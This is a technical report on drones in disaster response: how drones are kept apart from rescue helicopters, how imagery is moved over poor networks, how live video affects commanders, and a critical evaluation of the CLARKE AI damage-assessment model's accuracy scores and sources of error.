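| 500 to 700 feet | Rescue helicopters travelling west |
| 800 to 1,000 feet | Rescue helicopters travelling east |
| 1,000 to 1,200 feet | Other helicopters travelling east |
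| 1,300 to 1,500 feet | Other helicopters travelling west |
| 2,000 feet and above | Aeroplanes |

The bands leave at least 100 feet between a drone and a helicopter that is passing through, but they do not separate a drone from a helicopter that is searching, which may use every height open to the drone. The plan therefore also bars drones from flying within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of a crewed aircraft. A drone pilot who hears a helicopter but cannot see it must land immediately.

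A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers a nautical mile in 36 seconds. A drone just below 400 feet that descends at 4 metres a second needs about 30 seconds to land, so its pilot has about six seconds to notice a helicopter approaching from a nautical mile away and react. From 200 feet, the descent takes about 15 seconds, which leaves the pilot about 21. However, the camera covers a narrower strip of ground when the drone flies lower.

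Helicopter pilots cannot be expected to avoid a drone at the last moment. At Staten Island, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a Black Hawk's co-pilot saw the drone seconds before impact and tried to descend but could not avoid it. The helicopter was at 274 feet. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on Daytona Beach describes a helicopter pilot at 200 to 300 feet who saw the drone in front of the windscreen and also failed to avoid it. At Ingram, the drone team had a second pilot assigned to look and listen, but the collision still happened.

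A written gap between bands can also be smaller than it looks. Let $H$ be the helicopter's lowest permitted height above the ground, $h$ the height on the drone pilot's screen, $t$ how far the launch site lies above the ground being mapped, and $e$ the combined error of both aircraft's instruments. The remaining margin is

$$M = H - (h + t) - e.$$

The Texas limits of 400 and 200 feet leave a margin of 200 feet. A launch site 100 feet above the river and a combined error of 50 feet reduce that margin to 50 feet. A drone crew can recover some of the lost margin by launching from lower ground or by subtracting the height difference from its own limit.

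Suppose one drone crew is mapping houses in a flooded valley while rescue helicopters cross overhead at 500 feet or more. The air boss could assign the crew a marked section of the valley for 20 minutes, with a ceiling of 200 feet. After a drone and a helicopter collided while filming a race in 2020, the NTSB suggested similar precautions: defined operating areas, visual observers and agreed criteria for breaking off.

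**A helicopter has to descend.** Its crew spots someone on a roof inside the drone's section. The crew calls the air boss and stays above 500 feet while the air boss orders the drone down. The helicopter descends only after the drone pilot has landed on the nearest clear ground and reported "drone on the ground". Having the drone descend to 50 feet and wait, as the Texas team did, would not be enough, because a helicopter lifting someone from a roof may come almost as low.

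The person on the roof may not be able to wait for this exchange. The helicopter crew can go in without confirmation, but should then assume the drone is still flying. The air boss can save time by ordering drones down when a helicopter enters the valley to search, before its crew finds anyone.

**Someone misses a radio call.** North Carolina's drone pilots listen on 123.025 megahertz unless they are in or near controlled airspace, but dispatchers mainly reach them by mobile phone, and service failed in many places during Helene. In Texas, a radio manager told legislators that it took about five days to bring in equipment that solved most of the communication problems between agencies, according to The Texas Tribune. The collision happened on the fourth day. The equipment was mobile radio and phone towers, so the delay may have nothing to do with why the drone team heard no helicopter.

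A silent radio can mean an empty sky, a helicopter on another channel or a dead battery. Crews should therefore test the radio with the air boss before launch and stay on the ground if nobody answers. The 20-minute limit helps if contact fails later, because the drone must land when its permission expires unless the air boss renews it. A helicopter crew that cannot reach anyone then knows when the section should be empty, provided the drone crew has kept to the limit.

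**When a drone loses its link**, the automatic return described earlier begins with a climb to a preset height. If that height is 100 metres (about 330 feet), a drone with a 200-foot ceiling will leave its band, and the pilot will be unable to stop it. Under North Carolina's bands, the drone would stay below helicopters in transit but could climb through the path of one that is searching.

Before launch, the crew should set the return height below the ceiling and above every obstacle between the mapping area and the launch site. If a power line is 190 feet high and the ceiling is 200, the crew needs another launch site. When the link fails, some drones can instead hover or land where they are. A hovering drone is easier to avoid because it stays in a known place, but it can block a rescue until its battery runs down. Landing clears the air sooner, but the drone may come down in floodwater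 or on someone.

When the link fails, the drone pilot should immediately give the air boss the drone's last position, return height and route home. Helicopters can then avoid that route, but the drone may not follow it. In November 2024, a Mavic 3 Enterprise on an automated mapping flight in Surrey, England, began behaving erratically and did not respond to its pilot's command to return. CHIRP, a British safety-reporting programme, thought the flight logs suggested that the drone had hit something in the air after the pilot sent the command. Unless someone sees the drone on the ground, the air boss should therefore follow the wildfire rule and wait until its battery would have run out.

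### What electronic tracking can add

The FAA's remote identification rule requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position and height, and the location of the controller or launch site. A suitable phone or ground receiver nearby can pick up the signal. If a receiver was in range at Ingram and stored the signals, staff could have checked the number against their roster that afternoon and learned that the drone belonged to the state police.

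Remote identification does not by itself keep a helicopter away from a drone. It uses short-range radio signals that hills and buildings can block, and helicopter crews do not normally have a display for them. Someone on the ground has to notice the drone, recognise the danger and call the crew in time, and a helicopter flying at 100 knots travels 1.5 kilometres in half a minute.

Crewed aircraft use a different system, called ADS-B, to broadcast their position about once a second. FAA rules generally bar small drones from transmitting ADS-B signals, because large numbers of them could crowd the frequency. But a drone can carry a receiver, and some DJI models use one to warn the drone's pilot of approaching aircraft, to which the drone must give way. The warning appears only if the other aircraft is transmitting, and military helicopters do not always transmit.

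Allowing rescue drones to transmit would help only crews whose aircraft can display the signal. Broderick reports in *NTSB Spotlights Weaknesses In FAA And Army Helo Ops* that older-model Black Hawks without traffic displays or collision-avoidance systems were common around Washington. One of them collided with an airliner there in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* examines the limits of relying on pilots to see and avoid one another. The published account of the Ingram collision does not describe the helicopter's equipment.

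Position trackers are more useful for planning than for preventing an imminent collision. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022) points out that supervisors can use satellite positions to divide the airspace with safe horizontal and vertical margins. North Carolina's plan provides for eight teams with 16 drones, tracked on two online dashboards and a map of mission requests. It also places a drone liaison officer in the air operations centre, who can see when two teams are about to work in the same valley and move one. But if a tracker sends a position every five minutes, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 3 kilometres between reports. The dashboards also need the internet connections that Helene cut.

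Developers are also working on systems that steer a drone away from other aircraft automatically. The review lists one of these, ACAS-Xu, as ongoing work. Such a system would be especially valuable when the link is lost and the pilot can no longer control the drone. It would still have to detect the helicopter and, near the ground, avoid trees, wires and people as well.

Agencies can write down a separation rule and practise it without waiting for this equipment. They may need it soon, since National Guard Black Hawks were back in the Kerrville area for search and rescue on 16 July 2026 (Ortiz, 2026, *Texas National Guard Black Hawks support severe weather response*). In a useful first exercise, which needs no helicopter, the air boss orders every drone down without warning, and staff time how long it takes for the last crew to confirm it has landed. If that takes 90 seconds, a helicopter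 flying at 100 knots would have covered 2.5 nautical miles, so a one-mile buffer is too small.

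## Getting imagery to decision-makers without swamping them

When a drone lands, its pictures are still on a memory card, and the person who needs them may be 20 kilometres away. The pictures can be delayed because the network is too slow for the files or because staff have more material than they can look at. People call both problems information overload, but a faster link solves only the first and can make the second worse.

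### From the memory card to the map

*Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) tracks how images were moved during the first four days of drone work after Hurricane Ian. Crews left a forward base near dawn and flew for 20 to 40 minutes at a time. After each job they took out the memory card and drove to the next one. Most returned with the whole day's pictures at about the same time in the late afternoon.

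Data managers at the base then copied the cards and uploaded the pictures to remote computers, which stitched them into detailed maps. The managers checked the maps and put them where other agencies could open them. At CURSE, the May 2026 exercise in Florida and Missouri, the data manager also ran the AI model on the imagery and checked its output before release.

The crews collected 46 gigabytes (GB) on the first day, 47 on the second, 369 on the third and 174 on the fourth. Manzini and colleagues later gave 47 to 369 GB a day as the range at "recent disasters", but both figures come from consecutive days of this response. Between those two days, the number of crews rose from five to nine, and their main work shifted from filming bridges and buildings to mapping whole neighbourhoods. One crew also handed in its data twice, and the data managers did not notice at the time.

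The team had brought six kinds of wireless connection, including satellite terminals and phones on two commercial networks. During at least one hour on each of the four days, the crews collected more data than the best available connection could have uploaded.

The table gives a rough calculation of the size of the problem at three upload speeds. The first is 9 GB an hour, based on an account from Florida published by NASCIO (2023), the association of US states' technology chiefs, which says the satellite internet service Starlink can upload at up to 20 megabits a second. This is a nominal maximum, not a speed measured after the hurricane. The second is half that speed, which might be all that is available when others share the connection. The third is the 60 GB an hour that Manzini and colleagues consider ideal.

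| Upload speed | Time for 47 GB | Time for 369 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 10.4 hours | 82 hours |
| 20 megabits a second (Starlink's nominal maximum) | 5.2 hours | 41 hours |
| 133.3 megabits a second (60 GB an hour) | 47 minutes | 6.2 hours |

A link running nonstop at Starlink's top speed would send 216 GB a day. It would still have had 153 GB of the third day's pictures left to send when the crews started collecting the fourth day's 174 GB.

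The files were much smaller after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, but the researchers running the AI model still waited about a day for each set. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report 14.1 GB of pictures from Debby and a 7 GB map from Helene. Starlink at its top speed would have sent them in about 94 and 47 minutes, so file size alone does not explain the wait. Connections in the field were poor, and responders used them for more pressing work first. Agreeing on the order in which responders use the connection may therefore matter as much as its speed.

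Delays can also occur at the receiving end. Pennsylvania's emergency agency shared 456 GB of pictures from a crewed aircraft through a website, and the researchers had to download them all in a browser before copying them to the computer that ran the model.

Networks were intact at the CURSE exercise, but uploading a map still took an estimated hour, while the AI took 3.5 minutes. An instant model would have cut the total from about 64 minutes to 60.

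### Cars, smaller pictures and field computers

After Hurricane Ian, the data managers first drove 40 minutes to a university, where the wireless network was also too slow. They then made nightly trips to the Collier County emergency operations centre, the nearest one with a working wired connection. Moving 369 GB by car in 40 minutes is equivalent to about 550 GB an hour, or 60 times Starlink's top speed, not counting the time to copy the cards and upload the files at the other end. However, a picture taken at nine in the morning did not leave the base until the evening.

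For a file of $V$ gigabytes, a link that carries $r$ gigabytes an hour, and a journey that takes $D$ hours including any wait for the car, sending is quicker when

$$\frac{V}{r} < D.$$

At Starlink's top speed, uploading 6 GB takes as long as a 40-minute drive, so anything larger arrives sooner by car if the car is ready to leave. Manzini and colleagues report 8.5 GB for an average mission after Ian, which would go slightly faster by car. (This must be the median, since the 636 GB total divided by 31 missions is about 20 GB each, and a single mission produced 233 GB.) But if the car won't leave for ten hours, the link could deliver 90 GB before the drive begins. Data managers should therefore use the link for the most urgent files while they wait, and send the rest by road.

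Manzini and colleagues recommend arranging access to a wired connection at a nearby operations centre as early as possible. They also suggest a shared storage device so that several people can copy memory cards at once.

Crews can also send pictures at lower resolution. If each pixel covers twice the width of ground, the picture has a quarter as many pixels. After Helene, the crew at Dekle Beach shrank a map to 15 megabytes, which Starlink could send in six seconds at full speed. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres, which was detailed enough for a person to see a partly collapsed house. However, shrinking the map changed most of the AI model's labels, so the crew has to know whether a person or a model will read the picture.

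Some pictures are not worth sending. After Hurricane Ian, data managers received photographs of the Fort Myers Pier that a crew had taken without an assignment. They also received video from a crew that had tried to map a neighbourhood by filming it on a hand-flown route, although mapping required still pictures taken from directly above. A crew that knows what question it is answering can choose not to send such material.

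Edge computing goes further by processing data where crews collect it. Crews at the CURSE exercise already did part of this by stitching their own maps on laptops. If they could also run the damage model in the field, they would only need to send its results. The 3.5-minute figure comes from a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but Manzini and colleagues expect laptops with similar graphics chips to be about as fast.

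Checking the results is harder. The same researchers want a data manager skilled in machine learning to inspect the model's output before anyone uses it, but few drone crews have one. Training one for each of the 23 teams in the exercise would be expensive, and sending the full map to a distant expert would bring back the upload delay.

As a compromise, the field laptop could send the labels with a small picture of each building. The map with the most buildings in the exercise had 149. At 200 kilobytes each, their pictures would total about 30 megabytes and take about 12 seconds to send at Starlink's top speed. The data manager could then check the labels without the whole map, but might miss a building that was absent from the software's list. Agencies would need to test this before relying on it, and the full map should still follow by car.

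### One specialist and a list of addresses

Even with a perfect network, someone has to look at the images that arrive. Drone crews rarely have the time or software to pick out the best ones, and according to Manzini and colleagues they instead "flood responders with large volumes of unfiltered data". Yet the crew may have spent the day looking at the area and already know which few images matter.

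During the response to Hurricane Debby, the AI team supplied its results as coloured maps, charts and files for mapping software. The developers had assumed that emergency managers would find the mapping files easy to use and prefer them. But managers without mapping software or training could not easily use these files on their own, and the drone operation had access to only one mapping specialist at an emergency operations centre, who was soon overloaded.

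For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, as the managers had suggested. Anyone with an ordinary computer could open these, and a supervisor could give a crew a page of addresses without asking the specialist to make a map.

A list does not show that six damaged houses stand behind the same washed-out bridge, and a wrong address in one row can send a crew to the wrong street. At the CURSE exercise, the data manager produced the same results in several formats, including a mapping file, an image and a spreadsheet. This lets each recipient choose a format, but staff then have to know which version is the latest. Manzini and colleagues do not report how much time the new formats saved during the Helene response, or whether the specialist's workload fell.

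### What live video does to a commander's attention

Live video avoids the wait for a map and can show a fire as it spreads. In tests by the FAA, drones flew over live-fire training for airport fire crews and streamed video to responders. The researchers concluded from the footage and participants' feedback that thermal and ordinary cameras significantly improved incident commanders' awareness of the situation. They set a minimum resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels for ordinary video. Crews working after Hurricane Ian could not have relied on streaming, because their connections in the field were too poor.

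Li, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors in Emergency Rescue*, measured how live video affected a team's performance. They put 40 people into pairs, with one person as the commander and the other searching a virtual collapsed building. Each pair did the task four times, twice using only voice and twice with live video from the searcher's viewpoint, and swapped roles halfway through. The researchers excluded one pair's results as outliers. The remaining pairs finished sooner, walked less and reported a lower workload with video than with voice alone.

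The recorded conversations suggest why. With voice alone, the commander had to keep asking what the searcher could see to work out the searcher's location, whereas with video the commander could compare the view with the map.

Li and colleagues report a surprisingly strong effect on workload, with a partial eta squared of 0.99. This statistic measures how much of the remaining variation in scores comes from the change of method once other known factors are set aside. It shows how large the difference in scores was compared with the unexplained variation, but not how far the scores fell, so it does not establish their claim that video removed nearly all the stress of voice communication. The participants also had no rescue training, and the task involved only navigation.

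*Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task* tested eight incident commanders in a simulated emergency with a video feed like one from a drone. Nearly all of them missed important changes that happened outside the camera's view, although they could have learned about them from more traditional sources. The study concluded that the commanders trusted the video too much, searched less for information elsewhere, and did little to check one source against another.

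Eight commanders are too few to estimate how often this would happen at real incidents. To measure how much the video contributes, researchers would also need to know how often commanders without a feed miss the same changes. Still, the participants were real commanders, and the task resembles a drone deployment more closely than navigating a ruin does.

The two experiments are consistent because the picture contained the answer to the commander's question in the virtual building, while some of the most important information in the command exercise was somewhere else. A drone feed is likely to help a commander who wants to know whether the roof is on fire, but it may distract the same commander from a radio report about a gas leak in the basement.

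Adding more feeds may not help. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced operators coped well with video from two drones, and many used one camera for a wide view and the other to follow the target. They had difficulty with three feeds, though that test also covered a wider area, so the number of feeds may not have been the only cause. Their only job was to operate the drones, whereas an incident commander also has to listen to the radio and give orders.

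Another option is to have someone watch the video for the commander. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes a field trial with two volunteer fire departments in which a drone officer stood beside the commander. The officer watched the video on a handheld device, assessed it and passed on the information. This protects the commander's attention, but the officer now decides what the commander hears and can also trust the video too much.

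An experiment in *Unified command?* (Wolbers, 2024) suggests that the officer should not talk all the time. In it, 112 Dutch fire commanders watched five video clips of a fire at a storage facility. After each clip, they answered 15 true-or-false questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what might happen next. Forty-four worked alone, 34 could update a partner between watching a clip and answering, and 34 could talk to a partner throughout. Those working alone scored highest.

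Wolbers concluded that occasional consultation would work better than commanding in pairs. The experiment only partly supports this reasonable conclusion, because the group that talked after each clip also scored lower than those working alone. The results are preliminary, and Wolbers calculated that the study would have needed 156 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The commanders also could not move around or look for information, so the experiment could not show the benefit of sending a partner to check the back of the building.

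Software might direct a commander's attention. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports an experiment in a realistic military command centre, where cues based on eye tracking improved mission commanders' performance. This is promising for command rooms with fixed screens, but a fire chief working outdoors beside an engine would need something simpler.

### People have to interpret a shared picture together

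Researchers who study how people understand emergencies put more weight on what happens among the people using a common operating picture than on the display itself. Two agencies can look at the same map and draw different conclusions. Yet agencies often describe the common operating picture as a display, so buying one can seem like a solution.

In *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, Pak and Mostafavi (2025) describe three levels of situational awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In a disaster, no single person can do all three for the whole incident. In one of their examples, a mapping specialist sees water rising near an electricity substation, field crews report washed-out roads and an operations centre tracks space in shelters. Someone has to combine these facts to realise that a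 power cut may soon force people out of their homes while the road to the shelter is closed.

Even if the specialist put all three facts on the map, the staff could still miss the connection. A red mark on a house may mean "unsafe to enter" to a building inspector, "search here first" to a rescue team and "this family needs shelter" to a welfare officer. A street without marks may be undamaged, or no drone may have photographed it.

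Agencies do not all need to know the same things. Wolbers reviews research arguing that commanders with different jobs can work well with different levels and kinds of awareness. Pilots need to know about the power line beside the road, while shelter staff need to know that the road is closed. But they need a way to discover when one person's assumption conflicts with what another person knows.

That takes conversation, which seems to conflict with the result of Wolbers's experiment. But the experiment tested how well commanders noticed and understood details in a video, and talking may have distracted them from watching it. The research on shared interpretation is more about whether a group can catch a mistaken idea that everyone has started to act on. These discussions take time, so it makes sense to hold them at set points, such as before approving the next action plan, and otherwise to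 interrupt only for danger.

At those meetings, the planning chief could ask each agency what the latest map changes for them and what they know that contradicts it. The second question is more useful because it gives the person with the radio report about the basement a reason to speak. Pak and Mostafavi offer a framework but have not tested such a meeting, so an exercise would be needed to find out whether it catches errors.

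### Can AI summaries cure overload?

Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* presents AI as a way to manage the "data avalanche". A model rates the damage shown in the pictures and produces a summary for emergency managers. Thomas Manzini, who helped develop the CLARKE damage model, says the aim is to get "the right information to the right people at the right time".

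A model that labels 415 buildings in 18 minutes spares someone from searching enormous photographs for each one. In tabletop exercises in Florida, emergency managers told Manzini they were open to results with 50 per cent accuracy if they could have them within a day. They valued speed highly, but errors are easier to accept in an exercise than after sending a crew to the wrong house.

However, a summary reduces the load on the network only if the model runs near the crew, and after Debby and Helene it ran remotely. The data manager also has the new job of checking the model's output. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that relying on their own research team for this is unsustainable. During Debby, many managers needed a specialist to interpret the format of the summaries, and the only one available was already overworked.

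Summaries may also discourage people from looking elsewhere. Nearly all of the eight commanders missed changes that the video did not show, and a table of damaged buildings shows even less than a video. It omits a blocked road or a family on a roof unless somebody adds them. This comparison is a reason for caution, but no experiment described here tested commanders with AI summaries.

The workflow at CURSE gave people little chance to correct one another. Manzini and colleagues write that drone crews, data managers and emergency managers worked separately, usually without direct contact. The data manager put the results in shared storage without knowing who would use them or for what decision. A pilot who had seen water in a street might never learn that the map showed its houses as undamaged. More broadly, Roberts, Misra and Tang argue in *Crisis Governance, Emergency Management, and the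 Digital Revolution* that digital tools have increased the potential for distraction, overload and unclear roles in crisis management.

The available evidence supports the claim that AI can reduce the time people spend looking through pictures for damage, but it does not show whether AI also reduces overload. To test this, an agency could run an exercise in which half the teams get the ordinary pictures and the other half get an AI summary with access to the same pictures. The organisers would add an important fact that appears only in a radio report. They could then compare how long each team took to decide, how many errors it made, whether it noticed the report and how much extra work the data manager had to do.

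### What to send, to whom and when

A workable rule is to send the smallest thing that answers the question, in a form the recipient can already open, before the decision it is meant to inform. The original pictures stay on the card or a copied drive until they can follow. For a flood or hurricane, the rule could look like this:

| What the crew or data manager has | Who gets it | Form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
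| A person in danger | Nearest crew and its supervisor | Radio call with the location, then one picture if the link allows | Immediately |
| An answer to a supervisor's question | The supervisor who asked | One sentence and one or two marked pictures | As soon as the drone lands |
| Live video | A drone officer beside the commander | Video for the officer, short spoken reports for the commander | Urgent changes at once, the rest at agreed times |
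| Checked damage labels | Field supervisors and planning staff | Address list for supervisors, map file for the mapping specialist | Before the next planning meeting |
| The full set of pictures | Data manager, then planning section | Copied drive | On the next car, with urgent files sent first |

Every item except the radio call should state when the picture was taken, the area it covers and any part of the requested area that the crew did not see. The commander should be able to ask for the original, especially when the summary conflicts with a report from the ground. In 2001, the fire chiefs at the World Trade Center did not receive the helicopter crews' observations, so a rule for reducing traffic must never hold back an urgent warning just because nobody requested it.

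For an ordinary request, the message to the supervisor might read: "Four houses have collapsed on Gull Road, numbers 12 to 18. The pictures were taken at 14:10. Trees hid the east side." The supervisor can send a crew to the four houses and ask someone to check behind the trees.

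## Checking an AI damage assessment before acting on it

If an AI model had picked out the four collapsed houses on Gull Road, somebody should check its work before the supervisor sends a crew. The checker needs to know how the model assigns labels and what tends to make them wrong. The best-documented example of such a model is CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices), the Texas A&M system that emergency managers used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

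### From a map to one label per building

CLARKE takes an orthomosaic and a file of known building outlines, usually one that Microsoft made from satellite pictures. The model assigns a damage category to each pixel, and the software adds up the results inside each outline to give the building a single label. CLARKE does not search for buildings itself, so a house missing from the file gets no label. If half of an outline lies on the lawn, the building's label depends partly on pixels of grass.

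The labels come from the Joint Damage Scale, which researchers designed for pictures taken from above. The table shortens the version in Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), *Now you see it, Now you don't*.

| Label | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, fire, or damage to the structure or roof |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, slight burns or some water around the building |
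| Major damage | A wall or roof has partly collapsed, or signs of flooding surround the building |
| Destroyed | The building has collapsed, burned out, gone under water or disappeared |
| Un-classified | The outline contains no obvious building or debris |

"Un-classified" means that there seems to be nothing to assess, for example because someone demolished the house before the storm. It is easy to misread as meaning that the model had low confidence. The scale also leaves out damage that a camera cannot see. A house that flooded and then drained may look undamaged from the air.

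The developers trained the model on part of a collection of 21,716 labelled buildings from ten US disasters and tested it on the rest. *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) describes how 130 annotators labelled the images. Reviewers corrected or sent back 10.4 per cent of the image tiles, and a committee then changed 5.9 per cent of the building labels. About two-thirds of the buildings come from Hurricane Ian. The collection contains only 1,384 destroyed buildings, compared with 11,269 that had no visible damage, and includes no earthquakes or tsunamis.

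### What a score of 0.554 means

CLARKE's developers tested how it might perform in a new disaster by holding back four of the ten disasters from training. They trained eight model designs on 17,624 buildings from the other six, then tested them on 4,092 buildings from Hurricanes Michael and Idalia, a tornado outbreak in Kentucky and a wildfire in Florida. This is a harder test than holding back a few streets from each disaster, because the training data includes nothing from the test towns.

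The developers scored the designs with a measure called F1. For one damage category, precision $P$ is the share of buildings given that label that deserve it, and recall $R$ is the share of buildings deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a storm destroys ten houses, and a model marks eight houses as destroyed, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67.

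Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the scores for all five categories, so the rare "destroyed" category counts as much as the common "no damage". The best design scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Manzini and colleagues chose that design for the two hurricanes.

Macro F1 gives each of the five damage classes equal weight, however many houses are in it. A model with a macro F1 of 0.554 could therefore have got much more than 55.4 per cent of the labels right, if it did well on undamaged houses, which are numerous, and badly on the rest. An emergency manager should ask for the score for each class, and above all for the recall on destroyed buildings.

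### What changed the labels at Dekle Beach

CLARKE assessed 415 buildings, 222 in one Florida county hit by Hurricane Debby and 193 in two others hit by Hurricane Helene. People inspected every result before it went to emergency managers, but nobody compared the labels with inspections on the ground. The developers' own account of the two hurricanes says that it is not a study of accuracy, although Manzini and Gottron write in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the deployment proved the models' "theoretical rigor".

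The developers first ran the model on a map of Dekle Beach that the field crew had shrunk. When they later received the full-resolution version and ran the model again, the labels changed for 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6 per cent). They also ran the model with the building outlines as supplied and then after moving them into place, and the labels differed for 18 buildings (39.1 per cent).

Both figures measure disagreement between two runs of the same model. They don't show which run was right, but the developers had good reason to distrust the shrunken map, because its pixels were 25.3 centimetres wide and those in their collection ranged from 1.77 to 12.7 centimetres. A data manager can compare pixel sizes this way before running the model.

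In a later paper, Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1 per cent as a loss of performance, which goes further than the evidence. On the four test disasters, where they had correct labels for comparison, using the original outlines lowered the macro F1 from 0.554 to 0.524. The average effect was modest, but it can be severe on a particular map. In one example from Pennsylvania, moving the outlines changed six of seven labels.

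Outlines miss their buildings for several reasons, including errors in satellite positions, drone positions and map stitching. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, found an average gap of about 2.8 metres across 21,619 outlines. The area shared by the original and corrected outlines, divided by the total area covered by either, averaged 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match.

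The outlines were misaligned by different distances and in different directions within a single map, so moving them all three metres east might align those on one street but worsen the errors on the next. At Dekle Beach, the developers drew 13 corrections by hand, and software applied the nearest one to each of the 46 outlines.

### The CURSE exercise as a test

Before the CURSE exercise, CLARKE had assessed only four new drone maps in real use. The exercise added nine, seven from Florida and two from Missouri. Manzini and colleagues report a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings and call CLARKE's building assessment "mature".

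Micro F1 pools all the buildings before calculating the score. When every building has one correct label and receives one label, each mistake counts once as a false alarm for the wrong category and once as a miss for the right one, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of buildings labelled correctly. A score of 0.834 on 320 buildings means about 267 correct labels and 53 wrong ones.

Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a rule that called every building undamaged would have been right for 289 of them and scored about 0.90. CLARKE scored lower than that, even though the rule could never find a damaged building. CLARKE may still be useful, but its score is almost no evidence that it can find damage. The table shows how much two models with the same score could differ.

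| | Damaged buildings labelled correctly (of 31) | Undamaged buildings labelled correctly (of 289) | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that recognises all the damage | 31 | 236 | 0.83 |
| A model that recognises none of it | 0 | 267 | 0.83 |
| Calling everything undamaged | 0 | 289 | 0.90 |

A confusion matrix, which counts buildings by their true label and the label the AI assigned, separates these cases. Manzini and colleagues include one, but they judge whether performance is acceptable by the overall score. An agency considering CLARKE should first check the matrix's entries for damaged buildings.

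The rule that calls every building undamaged would have scored only 0.19 on macro F1, the average of about 0.95 on one category and zero on the other four. The developers used micro F1 because the exercise had too few damaged buildings to assess every category. That is a fair reason for changing the measure, but with so few damaged buildings the exercise could not show how well the AI identifies them, which matters most after a hurricane.

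The rise from 0.554 to 0.834 also does not show that the system improved, because the two scores come from different measures and different buildings, and the model had changed too. CLARKE used an Attention U-Net for Hurricanes Debby and Helene, but its building model for the exercise combined a vision transformer with UperNet. In the earlier comparison, the best model that combined those two parts scored only 0.372, although the exercise version may have been trained differently.

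The developers give two other reasons for their verdict. The outlines needed no correction by hand, which saves staff time. The model also worked in Missouri, on terrain unlike Florida's, after doing poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania. But at least 86 of the 117 buildings on the Missouri maps were undamaged, so success there mainly shows that the model can recognise an intact roof in another state.

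Planners usually send drones where they expect damage, so CLARKE's training data contain no map of an entirely undamaged area. In the exercise, CLARKE gave wrong labels to between 22 and 53 of the 289 undamaged buildings, or 8 to 18 per cent. If the same rate held, a manager who used it to assess 1,000 undamaged houses could expect roughly 80 to 180 wrong labels.

Some of the mistakes had recognisable causes. A single outline covered a large apartment complex. The model marked a long factory as "un-classified", perhaps because the training data contain few large commercial buildings. It also gave this label to other buildings when early or late sunlight cast strong shadows. Drone crews can reduce shadows by flying near midday or under cloud, if the emergency allows it.

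Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that exercises are a good test of the workflow but a poor test of the model. The workflow held up in the exercise, so calling it "mature" seems fair, but the exercise does not justify calling the model's building damage assessments mature.

### Fifteen kilometres of road

CLARKE's road model labels stretches of road as clear, partly damaged or totally damaged. A partly damaged road may have scattered debris, shallow water or crumbling edges, and some vehicles may still get through. A totally damaged road has collapsed or is blocked by debris or deep water. In the training data, annotators also gave this label to roads they could not see clearly, so a road marked in red as totally damaged may only be hidden by trees.

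The model had done badly in earlier tests. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version used at Debby and Helene had a macro F1 of 0.393, measured by length of road. It scored 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for total damage and 0.005 for partial damage, which it almost never labelled correctly.

At CURSE, the model marked 35.3 per cent of 50.5 kilometres of road as damaged, or about 17.8 kilometres. The developers estimated the true share at about 5 per cent, or 2.5 kilometres, mostly roads obscured by vegetation or affected by construction. By that estimate, the model wrongly marked at least 15.3 kilometres. Drivers who avoided every marked road would have lost about a third of the usable network.

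They might risk the partly damaged roads and avoid only the red ones. The model marked about 14.4 kilometres red, so they would still avoid at least 11.9 kilometres unnecessarily.

The highest error rate came from a map with only 250 metres of road, where the model marked nearly 80 per cent of the roads as totally damaged. A dense urban map added far more to the total error because it had 22.85 kilometres of road and the model flagged half of it. Road lines that ran beside the actual road were probably the main cause of the errors. Shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees also contributed.

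After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, practitioners told the developers that they could tolerate false alarms much better than missed damage. They checked the flagged roads straight away and largely ignored the "clear" labels. They also accepted more errors if the results came sooner. This tolerance makes sense when the map flags a few fallen trees, but if it flags a third of the roads, crews either spend the day checking undamaged roads or start ignoring the flags too.

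False alarms become harder to notice when software turns the labels into directions. Manzini and Gottron describe route-planning software that uses CLARKE's road labels, and emergency managers in Florida liked its routes in tabletop exercises. A driver can question a red line across an open road, but a recommended route shows only a long detour, which gives the driver no reason to suspect that CLARKE mislabeled a shadow.

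Manzini and colleagues consider the road model unready, so for now the data manager can withhold its map and mark obvious blockages by hand.

### Satellites see less damage

Satellite-based AI damage models were used in disasters before CLARKE was. Researchers documented their use after the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The Rolling Fork team also compared the model's results with inspections on the ground, a comparison that CLARKE's developers have not yet published for their own system.

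The evaluation covered 830 buildings that inspectors had labelled on the ground, and classed each as either damaged or undamaged. The model's average precision, which summarises how accurate its damage alarms are as the threshold changes, was 0.81 or 0.86 out of a possible 1, depending on how the team converted the inspectors' categories. These figures don't show whether the model is better than CLARKE, because choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among CLARKE's five. The team also matched inspections to buildings up to 20 metres away, so it may have matched some to the wrong building.

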